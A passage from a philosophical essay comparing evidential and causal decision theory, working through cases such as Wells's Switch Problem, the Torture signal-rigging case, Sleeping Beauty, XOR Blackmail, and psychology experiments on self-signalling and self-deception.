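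The dispute therefore depends on whether the player's expectations about herself are part of the situation she faces. As Weatherson reports Ahmed's objection, evidentialists and causalists have different evidence about their later choices, so their decisions about the fee cannot be fairly compared. But the evidentialist expects to buy the box only because she is an evidentialist, and it would be odd to excuse her theory because she knows she will follow it. Weatherson also thinks the objection would undermine the original argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers expect to choose differently, so a one-boxer thinks the opaque box probably contains a million and a two-boxer thinks it is probably empty.

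### Can average wealth decide between the theories?

Weatherson offers another case, in which the players do not differ in this way. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has not seen the coin hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon can predict almost perfectly what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. If her announcement doesn't help it guess, or is one it didn't expect, it guesses at random. Her payoffs are as follows.

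| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she announces Down, the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she announces Up, the demon will have foreseen that she announces Up either way and will guess at random, which gives her 34 on average. So she announces Down, and she averages 42 over the whole game.

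Causalists disagree about this choice, and some would also announce Down. Weatherson compares the evidentialist with followers of a version of CDT that Dmitri Gallow defends. They ask how much each act would improve on the alternative, given the prediction the demon probably made if they do that act. If the demon has predicted Up, then Up is worth 34 and Down 22, an improvement of 12. If it has predicted Down, then Down is worth 44 and Up 40, an improvement of 4. They therefore always announce Up, so the demon learns nothing and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

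When the coin lands tails, both kinds of chooser believe that they would have announced Up after heads and that the demon knew it. The evidentialist does better then, by 44 to 34. She does worse after heads, averaging 40 while the follower of Gallow's theory averages 220, although they make the same announcement. She could complain that the demon treats her badly because of what she would have done after tails. But this is much like the causalist's excuse in Newcomb's problem, which evidentialists have rejected.

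Weatherson argues against using average wealth to support EDT, without trying to refute EDT itself. If we replace the payoff of 400 with another positive number *x*, the evidentialist still averages 42 and her rival averages (108 + *x*) / 4, which is higher only if *x* is more than 60. But the value of *x* wouldn't change any choice either of them makes, so it is strange to let it determine which of them reasons better.

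Schwarz concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. Comparing how much people end up with bears on whether they chose rationally only if they faced the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Ahmed groups people by the evidence they have, so everyone in Newcomb's problem belongs to one group, in which one-boxers do better. Schwarz groups them by the facts they cannot control, which separates those with a full box from those with an empty one. Two-boxers then get $1,000 more than one-boxers in each group. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his grouping, and he thinks Ahmed has none either.

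In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to save a link between rationality and wealth on the causalist's behalf. He suggests that a good choice creates wealth, rather than merely going along with having received it. An heir with a large fortune may be a poor investor, and a one-boxer who receives a million has still given up $1,000 that she could have had. But suppose one envelope holds $20, and another holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take the $20, and nothing otherwise. People who take the uncertain envelope average $10, so they would have had $10 more with the other. People who take the $20 would have averaged $70 more with the uncertain one. Gallow's causalist therefore takes the uncertain envelope, because she forgoes less that way, and accepts that she will end up with half as much money on average. This will not convince anyone who thinks the aim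 is to have more money.

One of Wells's criticisms of EDT does not depend on comparing different people. If an evidentialist in Newcomb Coin Toss could make herself follow CDT for the rest of the game, she would, because she calculates that this would turn an expected loss of $1,000 into an expected gain of $1,000. A causalist would also make herself a one-boxer if she could do so before Newcomb's predictor examined her, but only because this would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The evidentialist cannot improve what is in her box, because the coin has already landed. As in Viewcomb, she has no reason to distrust her later beliefs or desires, yet she wants to make her next choice using a theory she rejects.

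## Can an evidentialist choose evidence to get the verdict she wants?

Wells's student has a test tomorrow and ought to study, but she would like to make it rational not to. She could drink a bottle of mouthwash, since she would then have to go to the hospital, but drinking it would be irrational. Taking a pill that makes her forget the test would also be irrational, since she expects that she would fail. A pill that taught her the whole syllabus would work, but only because she would no longer need to study. She wants an inquiry that she can rationally make, knowing for certain that it will make slacking off rational. Wells calls this rationalizing an act. He argued in his 2017 dissertation, *Evidence and choice*, and again in a 2020 article, that rationalizing an act is impossible, and that EDT nevertheless sometimes permits it.

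Ordinary inquiry can make an act rational by producing an unexpected result. A healthy non-smoker would be foolish to bet that she will get lung cancer before she is 70, but if a scan finds a tumour she should place the bet. A person can also be nearly sure which way an inquiry will go, like the traveller whose scan had a 99% chance of making plane A look slightly safer. But under Good's assumptions, no free inquiry can be certain to make slacking off better than studying if it isn't already. This conclusion assumes that the probability of each result is the same whichever act the student is considering. It also assumes that she can tell what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow point out that otherwise she might foresee which bet looking will favour.

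### The Switch Problem

Wells's counterexample to EDT drops the first assumption. One of two opaque boxes, A and B, holds $100, and Sue may take either box. Before she chooses, she may look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A predictor has already foreseen which box she will take. It tossed one fair coin to decide where to put the money and another to help set the switches, according to the following rules.

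| Predictor foresaw | Money is in | Red switch | Green switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | On | On |
| A | A | Off | On |
| A | B | Off | On |
| A | B | Off | Off |
| B | B | On | On |
| B | B | On | Off |
| B | A | On | Off |
| B | A | Off | Off |

The four cases for each prediction are equally likely. If Sue thinks she is as likely to take one box as the other, all eight cases are equally likely.

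Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and Sue looks at the red switch and finds it on. If she takes A, the predictor foresaw A, and the only such case with red on has the money in A, so taking A is worth $100. If she takes B, there are three possible cases, and the money is in B in two of them, so taking B is worth $66.67. If the red switch is off, the same reasoning gives $33.33 for A and nothing for B. So she should take A whether the red switch is on or off. If she looks at the green switch instead, she should take B whether it is on or off.

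| | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | $100 | $66.67 |
| Red off | $33.33 | $0 |
| Green on | $66.67 | $100 |
| Green off | $0 | $33.33 |
| Neither switch seen | $50 | $50 |

Sue can work this out before she looks. If she looks at the red switch, she will take A, and red is on in one of the four cases for A, so looking at it is worth 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 33.33 = $50. Looking at the green switch is also worth $50, as is taking either box straight away. EDT therefore permits all four options. By choosing a switch, Sue can choose which box EDT will require her to take.

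Wells assumes a perfect predictor only to simplify the arithmetic. If the predictor's reliability is *r*, then after Sue looks at the red switch, A is better than B by

100 × (2*r* − 1)² / ((3 − 2*r*)(1 + 2*r*)) dollars,

whether the switch is on or off. With a 75% reliable predictor the difference is about $6.67. Any predictor that does better than chance will do, whereas Newcomb Coin Toss needs one that is right about 97% of the time.

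### Why the average doesn't prevent this

Once Sue has decided to look at the red switch, she knows that she will take A. This is consistent with the rule that her expected later probability for any claim equals her present one. Her confidence that the money is in A will rise from 50% to 100% if red is on and fall to 33.3% if red is off, and the average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 50%. Looking is not what Salow calls a sure-win investigation, one that is certain to produce evidence for a particular claim, because finding the switch off would be evidence that the money is not in A.

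But an evidentialist compares the probability that the money is in A *given that she takes A* with the probability that it is in B *given that she takes B*. These probabilities are conditional on different choices, so they don't have to add up to 100%. They are 100% and 66.7% when red is on, and 33.3% and 0% when it is off, so A comes out ahead in both cases.

To get from these figures back to $50 for each box, one has to weight them differently. Red is on in a quarter of the cases for A but three-quarters of the cases for B:

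A: 1/4 × 100 + 3/4 × 33.33 = 50

B: 3/4 × 66.67 + 1/4 × 0 = 50

With any single set of weights, A would be $33.33 ahead. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reconstructs Good's proof for EDT assuming that a single set of weights applies to every option. The Switch Problem violates this assumption, but Good's conclusion still holds there because looking is no worse than choosing at once.

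This is Simpson's paradox again, except that the advantage disappears, rather than reverses, when the groups are combined. *Accounting for Context* (2026) retells, in simplified form, a well-known example from admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a larger share of men than of women, although each department admitted a larger share of women. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

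If 400 people take each box in the Switch Problem, their results should be roughly as follows.

| | People who take A | People who take B |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 100 of 100 win | 200 of 300 win |
| Red off | 100 of 300 win | 0 of 100 win |
| Total | 200 of 400 win | 200 of 400 win |

Like the men who applied to Berkeley, people who take B do worse in each group, but more of them are in the group with the higher success rate. When the same 800 people are grouped by the green switch instead, those who take B do better in both groups. Wells notes that Newcomb's problem and Newcomb Coin Toss each contain Simpson's paradox once, while the Switch Problem contains it twice, in opposite directions. He thinks this is considerably worse for EDT, because Sue can get either of two contradictory verdicts.

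### What would a causalist do?

A causalist compares the plain probabilities that the money is in A and in B, which do add up to 100%. If she thinks she is equally likely to take either box, four of the eight cases remain whichever switch she looks at and whatever it shows. The money is in A in two of them and in B in the other two, so she may still take either box.

If she is certain that she will take A, what she should do depends on the red switch. If it is on, the money must be in A, so she should take A. If it is off, there is a two-thirds chance that the money is in B, so she should take B. But she can't tell in advance which verdict she will get. Her probability that the money is in A starts at 50%, so if one result raises it, the other must lower it. Wells concludes that CDT handles the problem "much more sanely".

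It still has some trouble, though. Suppose the red switch is off and the causalist, who was sure that she would take A, now decides on B. If she becomes certain that she will take B, she must also conclude that the predictor foresaw this and put the money in A, which makes A look better again. This is the same instability as in the baseball bets. It may leave her unsure what to do, but it doesn't let her get the verdict she wants by choosing a switch.

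### Two partners who know they will quarrel

Wells brings out what is strange about the evidentialist's position by giving Sue a partner, Lu, who is just like her but speaks a different language. They will choose one box together and share its contents. Both are evidentialists, and neither cares at first which box they take. Sue looks at the red switch and finds it on, while Lu looks at the green switch and finds it off. They can't tell each other what they have seen. Sue now wants A and Lu wants B, so they start to fight.

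People with different evidence often disagree about what to do, even when they want the same thing. But Sue and Lu knew before looking that, whatever the switches showed, they would disagree, and which side each would take. Wells asks why they didn't start fighting before they looked. He thinks a fight would be perverse at any stage, because a fair coin decided where the money went.

If they could talk, they would have nothing to disagree about. If only the red switch is on, the predictor foresaw B, and the money is equally likely to be in either box. If only the green switch is on, the predictor foresaw A, and the money is again equally likely to be in either box. If both are on, they will find the money in whichever box they take, and if both are off, they won't find it in whichever box they take. So seeing one switch gives a reason to prefer one box, but seeing both never does. Sue can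 work this out too. After seeing that red is on, she values A at $33.33 more than B, even though she knows that looking at the green switch would remove her preference whatever it showed.

### Does this refute evidential decision theory?

If it is never rational to manipulate the demands of rationality in this way, a theory that permits it is false. Wells accuses EDT of "an irrational policy of managing its own requirements," and argues that people should not be able to control what rationality requires of them, because a theory that let them do so would come too close to telling them to do whatever they want. In Viewcomb, EDT at least forbids the look that would change its verdict. In the Switch Problem, an evidentialist adviser would tell Sue that she may take B and would not object to her looking at the red switch, while admitting that the adviser would forbid B once Sue had looked.

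One objection is that the argument relies on Sue's confidence that she will update correctly and follow EDT after looking. A causalist has different expectations of herself, and Ahmed bases his complaint about Newcomb Coin Toss on this difference in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him, although they reject EDT. The complaint has less force against the Switch Problem, which does not compare earnings. With a perfect predictor, everyone averages $50, however they choose.

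Wells answers by holding the beliefs fixed. He imagines a causalist who wrongly believes that she will follow EDT after looking. She expects the green switch to oblige her to take B, but Wells says that CDT will still allow her to take either box. That holds only if she is evenly split about what she will do. If she is certain that she will take B, then by Wells's own earlier reasoning she should take B if green is on and A if it is off. But she can't foresee whether green will be on, so Wells is still right that she can't use the switch to guarantee the verdict she wants. An evidentialist's preference after looking, by contrast, doesn't depend on what she expected to do, and her self-knowledge only allows her to predict it.

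Another objection is that Sue starts out indifferent between the boxes, whereas the student starts out with a duty to study. Wells responds by adding a one-cent prize for looking at a switch. Looking is then worth $50.01, so EDT forbids Sue from taking either box straight away. Yet she can make taking A obligatory by looking at the red switch. The boxes are still as good as each other, though, and Wells leaves open whether any case could match the student's exactly.

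There is a limit to what free evidence can do for an evidentialist here. Suppose she is certain that if she looks she will do *a*, and looking is no further evidence about the states once she takes that into account. Then

V(look) = Σₑ P(e | a) Σₖ P(K | a & e) u(a, K) = V(a).

The look is worth as much as *a* itself, so she may look only if *a* was already at least as good as every alternative. If slacking off is worse than studying, EDT forbids any free look of this kind that is sure to make slacking off rational. A payment could change that. In Viewcomb with a 60% reliable predictor, an evidentialist would look and then take both boxes if someone gave her more than $199,000 to do so. This is no stranger than accepting money to do something she would otherwise avoid.

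So free rationalization of this kind can only break ties, and EDT already permitted Sue to take either box. This makes it harder to accuse EDT of letting people do whatever they want. However, Wells sees no reason to think the tie makes Sue's power over the verdict less objectionable. Under Good's assumptions, she couldn't break even a tie in a direction she had chosen beforehand.

The underlying question is whether a preference Sue knows she will have should affect her preferences now. Arntzenius had already argued that EDT violates a principle linking present desires to foreseen ones. In *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz says that friends of EDT need to explain what is wrong with a related principle. The principle is roughly that someone who would prefer one act to another whatever the answer to some question should prefer it before learning the answer. Sue's case suggests a reply, since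 the principle would require her to prefer A to B because of the red switch and B to A because of the green one. No evidentialist could do both, so she has to deny that she must always adopt in advance a preference she foresees having. An opponent will answer that the principle is sound and that the conflict comes from evaluating acts by the news they bring.

Wells admits that he has no general proof that rationalization is impossible. A defender of EDT can therefore accept rationalization in contrived cases, and Wells leaves readers to decide whether it is "a feature of the theory or a bug." In the original Switch Problem, rationalization costs Sue nothing, since looking at either switch is free and leaves her expected winnings at $50.

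## Would an evidentialist rig a signal just for better news?

David Lewis also complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", referring to the proverbial ostrich that hides its head in the sand to avoid seeing danger. Richard Jeffrey's own description of the theory invites the comparison. As Gallow recalls in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Jeffrey saw no real difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as a news item, since "you make the news". In Viewcomb, the evidentialist has a later choice to protect. Lewis's charge would be more serious if she paid to distort a signal when she had no such choice.

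### Thermometers, pills and false alarms

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that she has a fever. She could hold her thermometer under the cold tap until it showed a normal temperature. This would not cure a fever, and we can assume that people with fevers are no more or less likely to do it than anyone else. So her probability of having a fever, given that she cools the thermometer, is still 30%, and an evidentialist sees no benefit in cooling it.

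A pill that made her certain she was well would be no better. After taking it she would give a fever a probability of zero, but EDT values the pill by the probabilities she has before taking it. If taking the pill is no evidence about her health, it doesn't improve her prospects. She might still want it to feel cheerful, but so might a causalist. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, as with this pill. They agree with him that EDT does not recommend the pill, but they think EDT mismanages the news in another way.

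They illustrate this with a company that can predict a customer's migraines and warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send her false warnings at random. If it sent as many false warnings as true ones, each warning would mean only a 50% chance of a migraine. She would have as many migraines as before, so an evidentialist would not pay the fee. But suppose she has just received a warning and cannot remember whether she paid. She would now be glad to learn that she did. If something she could do today were evidence that she had paid, EDT would give her a reason to do it.

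### Paying to break a warning light

Isaacs and Levinstein's main case, called Torture, has this feature. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a device shows him a light in each of two rounds. Each light has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

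If John doesn't pay, the light is a good indication of how the coin landed, and he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, he may already be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged in the first.

Suppose there are 200 such prisoners, half of whom face torture. If none of them pays, those facing torture see 180 red lights in total and the others see 20. If everyone who sees red pays, these totals rise to 189 and 29. Of the 100 who face torture, 90 see red in the first round and therefore again in the second, and nine of the other ten see green and then red. Of the 100 who will go free, ten see red twice and nine see green and then red.

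| | Red lights seen by the 100 facing torture | Red lights seen by the 100 going free | Share seen by those facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone who sees red pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

Rigging the device adds nine red lights to each group, which makes a red light a weaker sign of torture. If every red-light moment counts equally, John's credence in torture is 0.90 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Since he can spend at most $2, an evidentialist in his position would pay if avoiding torture were worth more than about $61 to her.

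Yet half of the prisoners face torture whether they pay or not. A causalist keeps her money, because nothing John does can change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein add that evidentialists can't defend paying by asking "Why ain'cha rich?", the question they use to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they end up a dollar or two poorer.

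If John had a clock that told him the round, he would have no reason to pay in the first round, because the device has not yet been rigged and his credence is 0.90 whether he pays or not. In the second round, it is too late to rig the device. But if he is still sure that he made the same choice in the first round, paying is evidence that he may be looking at a rigged light. His credence would be about 0.839 if he paid and 0.90 if he didn't. The appeal of paying therefore comes entirely from the second round, when paying has no effect.

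An evidentialist can point out that John is not fooling himself, whereas he would be if he took the pill. When people who pay see a red light, they really do face torture 86.7% of the time, so his lower credence is accurate. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, accepts that the theory recommends options that "scramble their own signals of bad news" and finds this defensible. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that John gets a more comforting figure only by giving himself bad news more often, which makes each red light weaker evidence of torture.

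They also argue that Eells's "tickle" defence does not help here, because whether John actually pays would still matter even if he noticed an urge to pay. Readers who think that memory loss is a failure of rationality can replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure that they will choose alike. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT would probably recommend not paying if it allowed only ratifiable acts, meaning acts that still look causally best supposing one has decided on them. They are sceptical of this requirement because it sometimes rules out every available act.

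### Sleeping Beauty and how to count red lights

The figures of 0.90 and 0.867 depend on a particular rule for self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is within a world. Philosophers often test such rules on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

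Some philosophers answer one-third. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads, and she has no way to tell which waking this is. Others answer one-half. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so they think she learns nothing about the coin by waking.

Each answer follows from a general rule. Let N(*w*) be the number of times in world *w* that the agent has exactly the evidence she has now.

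- If every moment counts equally, her credence in *w* is proportional to P(*w*) × N(*w*).
- Under compartmentalized conditionalization, her credence in *w* is proportional to P(*w*) if N(*w*) is at least 1, and is zero otherwise. She then divides that credence equally among the N(*w*) moments.

For Beauty, N is 1 after heads and 2 after tails, so counting moments equally gives heads a probability of one-third, and compartmentalized conditionalization gives it one-half.

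The choice of rule also affects what John should do. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, it matters only whether a prisoner sees red at least once. This is true of 99 of the 100 prisoners facing torture and 19 of the 100 going free. Paying doesn't change these numbers, because only someone who has already seen red can rig the device. John's credence is therefore 99/118, or about 0.839, whether he pays or not, so an evidentialist who follows this rule would not pay.

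Isaacs and Levinstein trace the objection to what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, on which evidence about one's own place in the world should not change one's beliefs about which world is actual. They note that most philosophers reject it, partly because of cases like this one. Suppose the captors replace each red flash with the sequence green, red, red, and each green flash with green, green, red. A red flash still seems to be some evidence of tails. But John is now certain to see both colours at some point, so the thesis implies that no flash gives him any evidence about the coin.

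They also change the original case so that the two rules agree. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John then can't have the same experience twice, so N(*w*) is never more than 1. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If nobody pays, an average of 90 of the 100 prisoners facing torture and ten of the 100 going free will see a dim red light. If everyone who sees red pays, those averages rise to 94.5 and 14.5. His credence in torture is again 0.90 if he doesn't pay and 0.867 if he does, so an evidentialist would pay under either rule. She could still use compartmentalized conditionalization to avoid paying in the original case, but then her decision would depend on whether the light's brightness varied.

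In this version John still has to be sure that he would make the same choice for a bright red light as for a dim one. Isaacs and Levinstein say that he would rather pay for every red light than for only one kind, but this seems wrong under their method of calculation. After seeing a dim red light, he would most like to learn that he pays only for bright ones, because his credence would still be 0.867 and he would save the dollar he is about to spend. But his reasons are the same for both kinds of light, so it is natural to assume that he would treat them alike.

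### XOR Blackmail

In a related case, the evidentialist pays in response to a message rather than tampering with a device. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a stock-trading AI system that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the system would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is a scandal or the system would pay, but not both. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

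Soares and Fallenstein called the case Evidential Blackmail, but it is now usually called XOR Blackmail, where "XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". In the version on the page *termite dilemma*, the owner of an apartment complex receives a letter asking for $1,000, and the possible bad news is a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects there that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail, since the letter's author makes no threat and did not put the termites there.

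Once the message has arrived, an evidentialist system reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Whether the system is disposed to pay affects only the circumstances in which it receives the message.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
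|---|---|---|---|
| System that would pay | Message arrives, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| System that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

For a system that would pay, the message guarantees that there is no scandal. But scandals are just as common for that system as for one that would refuse, and it loses $99.6 million more on average. Even an evidentialist would choose to be an agent that refuses if she could decide before the researcher made the prediction.

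With these stakes, an evidentialist would pay only if the predictor were right at least 99.8% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, a system that refuses after getting the message should think there is only a 28% chance of a scandal. Refusing then costs about $43 million on average, so an evidentialist would refuse. The payment demanded in the termite letter is much smaller relative to the possible damage. If the chance of termites were also 0.4%, an evidentialist would pay a predictor that was right just 54% of the time.

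Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge but that Torture supports it more strongly. In Torture, John only has to predict his own behaviour, and he directly manipulates the signal that gives him the news.

### Do people choose acts for the news they bring?

As Ahmed points out, facts about how people behave can't refute a theory of how they should behave. But psychologists have tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes without causing them.

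Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, the students held out each time until they could no longer bear the pain. After the first test, the experimenters told them that exercise changes tolerance of cold in a way that reveals an inborn heart condition that shortens life. Some heard that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and others heard the opposite. In the second test, most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told was a sign of a healthy heart.

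PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 students denied doing this on purpose and nine admitted it. Of those who denied it, 60% believed that they had the healthier type of heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it. With only nine students in the second group, this is weak evidence, but it is what we should expect if knowing that one has cheated makes the good news less convincing.

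An evidentialist who understood what she was doing would have no reason to cheat. Holding out longer is a sign of a healthy heart only if she isn't doing it for the sake of the result. Once she knows that she is, her time is no longer evidence about her heart. The students who denied cheating could take comfort from the test only because they were wrong about why they had done well. EDT doesn't recommend cheating in this way, just as it doesn't recommend the pill.

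Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, with 315 undergraduates, comes closer to evidential reasoning. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes on the paper, the students imagined belonging to one of two parties with four million supporters each, in a state that also had four million independents. Some read a theory that the independents would decide the election, and others read a theory that the result depended on which party got more of its supporters to vote. More students said they would vote if they had read that party turnout was decisive, although a single vote had the same causal effect under either theory.

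Unlike cheating on a medical test, a deliberate decision to vote can still be a sign of what like-minded people will do. A clear-headed evidentialist could therefore count that as a reason to vote. However, the students only said what they would do in an imaginary election, and some may have mistakenly believed that their own vote would cause others to vote.

### Sending signals to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain the cold-water result with a model of self-signalling, which Prelec had developed with Ronit Bodner. The model applies to people who care about some trait that they can't observe directly, such as the health of their heart. Leaving out a constant, the total utility of an act *x* is

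V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x).

Here θ₀ is the true value of the trait, and u(x, θ₀) is the ordinary utility of the act. The sum measures how pleasant or painful it would be to believe what the act indicates about the trait, and λ is the weight the person gives to this. The sum looks like the evidentialist's formula, but an evidentialist gains from having a healthy heart even if she never finds out. In this model, the person gains only if her beliefs about her heart improve.

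In the model, a person can interpret her own acts in two ways. She may take them at face value, ignoring her wish for good news, and so succeed in deceiving herself. Or she may be aware of that wish and discount her acts as evidence. Even then, she may feel forced to send the signal. For example, a student may not believe herself when she says she will finish her dissertation on time, but she would fully believe herself if she said she wouldn't. She therefore makes the optimistic claim just to avoid the bad news.

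To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec asked 85 Princeton students who could not read Korean to classify 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like". The students earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the characters again in a different order, and before seeing each one they guessed which kind it would be. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification. There was also a $40 bonus for the top three performers, which depended on accurate classifications for some students and on accurate guesses for the others.

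A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing the classification could not make the guess more accurate, and it risked losing two cents. The table shows how often students changed their original classification to one that matched their guess, and how often they changed it to one that contradicted their guess.

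| Bonus depended on | Changed to agree with the guess | Changed to contradict the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% of trials | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% of trials | 14.8 points |

Guessing might affect how a character looks, but that alone would not explain why the difference was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on the guesses. The students seem to have changed their answers partly to feel more hopeful about winning.

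Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) later tested the same idea with other traits in *Effort denial in self-deception*. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when this supposedly predicted the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite of what they had done. The same pattern appeared in a search for hidden pictures, where performance was supposedly a sign of self-control. These results support the original finding that people will change their behaviour to get a good result and then deny it.

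People who care about their self-image do not always send good signals. In an experiment reported in *Actions and the Self* (Regner and Matthey 2021), participants who had received money from another player decided how much to send back, given different chances that the transfer would go through. Models of self-signalling predict more generosity when a transfer is unlikely to go through, because looking generous then costs less. But people can also use the uncertainty as an excuse for selfishness, and Regner and Matthey found that this kind of self-deception was common.

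*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) provides the clearest evidence that people in these studies are not simply following EDT. In four experiments, Sloman and colleagues asked participants to track dots as quickly as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback about their speed was vague, not when it gave exact figures. Sloman and colleagues suggest that vagueness lets people treat a speed they have chosen as if they had only observed it. An evidentialist who thought that a chosen speed was still a sign of intelligence would have the same reason to adjust it when the feedback was exact.

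## Do causal decision theory and other theories also refuse free information?

Skyrms and Arntzenius showed that a causalist never has reason to refuse free information if looking is not itself evidence about the states. Suppose she expects to do aₑ after seeing result *e*. Looking cannot change *K*, so its present value to her is

U(look) = Σₖ P(K) Σₑ P(e | K & look) u(aₑ, K).

If looking is no evidence about *K*, then P(K) = P(K | look), so P(K) × P(e | K & look) = P(e | look) × P(K | look & e). For each result *e*, she therefore gives the states the same relative weights now as she will after seeing it. The act she will then think best is the one she now wants her later self to choose, so Good's proof still works.

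This assumes that only what she sees will change her beliefs about the states. In the baseball case, a causalist paid to stop the announcements because thinking about her own next bet kept changing her mind about which team would win.

### When looking is itself a sign

Maher gives an example of a causalist who refuses to look, and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz discusses a simplified version in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*. A psychologist called Professor Finkelstein has put one quarter in a black box and another in a white box. A participant may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. If she wins, she gets both coins, and if she loses, she pays $1. Before deciding, she may look in the white box but not in the black one. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and if he predicted that she would, he left the quarter in the black box heads up. Looking is therefore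 evidence that this quarter is heads up, but doesn't cause it to be.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −2. Suppose also that heads is 90% likely if she looks and 10% likely if she doesn't, and that she thinks she is equally likely to look or not. Her overall probability of heads is then 50%. Finally, suppose the coin in the white box provides no evidence about the other one.

Once she has looked, she will be 90% confident of heads. The bet will then be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so she will take it. If she doesn't look, she won't bet. An evidentialist assigns looking a value of 0.7, so she looks. A causalist values the same bet using her current probability of heads, which gives 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. She refuses to look, and would give up as much as half a unit of utility to avoid looking.

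She may refuse even if the white box is informative. Suppose the two coins match 80% of the time. By her present probabilities, she would gain 0.2 on average if she looked and then bet only if she saw heads. But she knows that she would also bet if she saw tails, because she would still be about 69% confident that the other coin was heads, and she finds the bet attractive whenever that confidence is above two-thirds. So looking is still worth −0.5 to her. She would agree to look only if the coins matched more than about 82% of the time.

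The conflict comes from the two sets of weights. For a causalist, looking is worth

U(look) = Σₑ P(e | look) Σₖ [P(K) / P(K | look)] P(K | look & e) u(aₑ, K).

The ratio in square brackets is 1 for every state when looking is not evidence. Here it is about 0.56 for heads and 5 for tails, so she gives tails five times as much weight now as she will after she has looked. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's illustration of the refusal contains a slip. It also makes heads 90% likely if the participant looks, but it leaves her either 80% or 40% confident of heads afterwards, with equal probability, and those figures average 60% when they should average 90%. The simpler example shows the conclusion is still right.

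Maher concludes more generally that, by CDT's own standards, an agent may do better not to use CDT for later choices. The causalist in Finkelstein's experiment would like her later self to ignore what looking indicates, but by then she will bet if she follows CDT. If she could control that later choice, she would have no reason to refuse to look. She is in a similar position to the evidentialist in Newcomb Coin Toss, who wanted to make her next choice using a theory she rejected.

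Maher adds that a causalist who expects to go on following CDT may even take one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable and she now thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, she can accept a bet that pays her $10,000 if the opaque box is empty and costs her $20,000 if it is full. If she has taken both boxes, she will be 90% sure that the opaque one is empty, and will accept. If she has taken only one, she will decline. By her present probabilities, the bet loses $5,000 on average, which is more than the $1,000 she would gain from the second box, so she takes one box to stop herself from betting later.

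### Ratifiable acts

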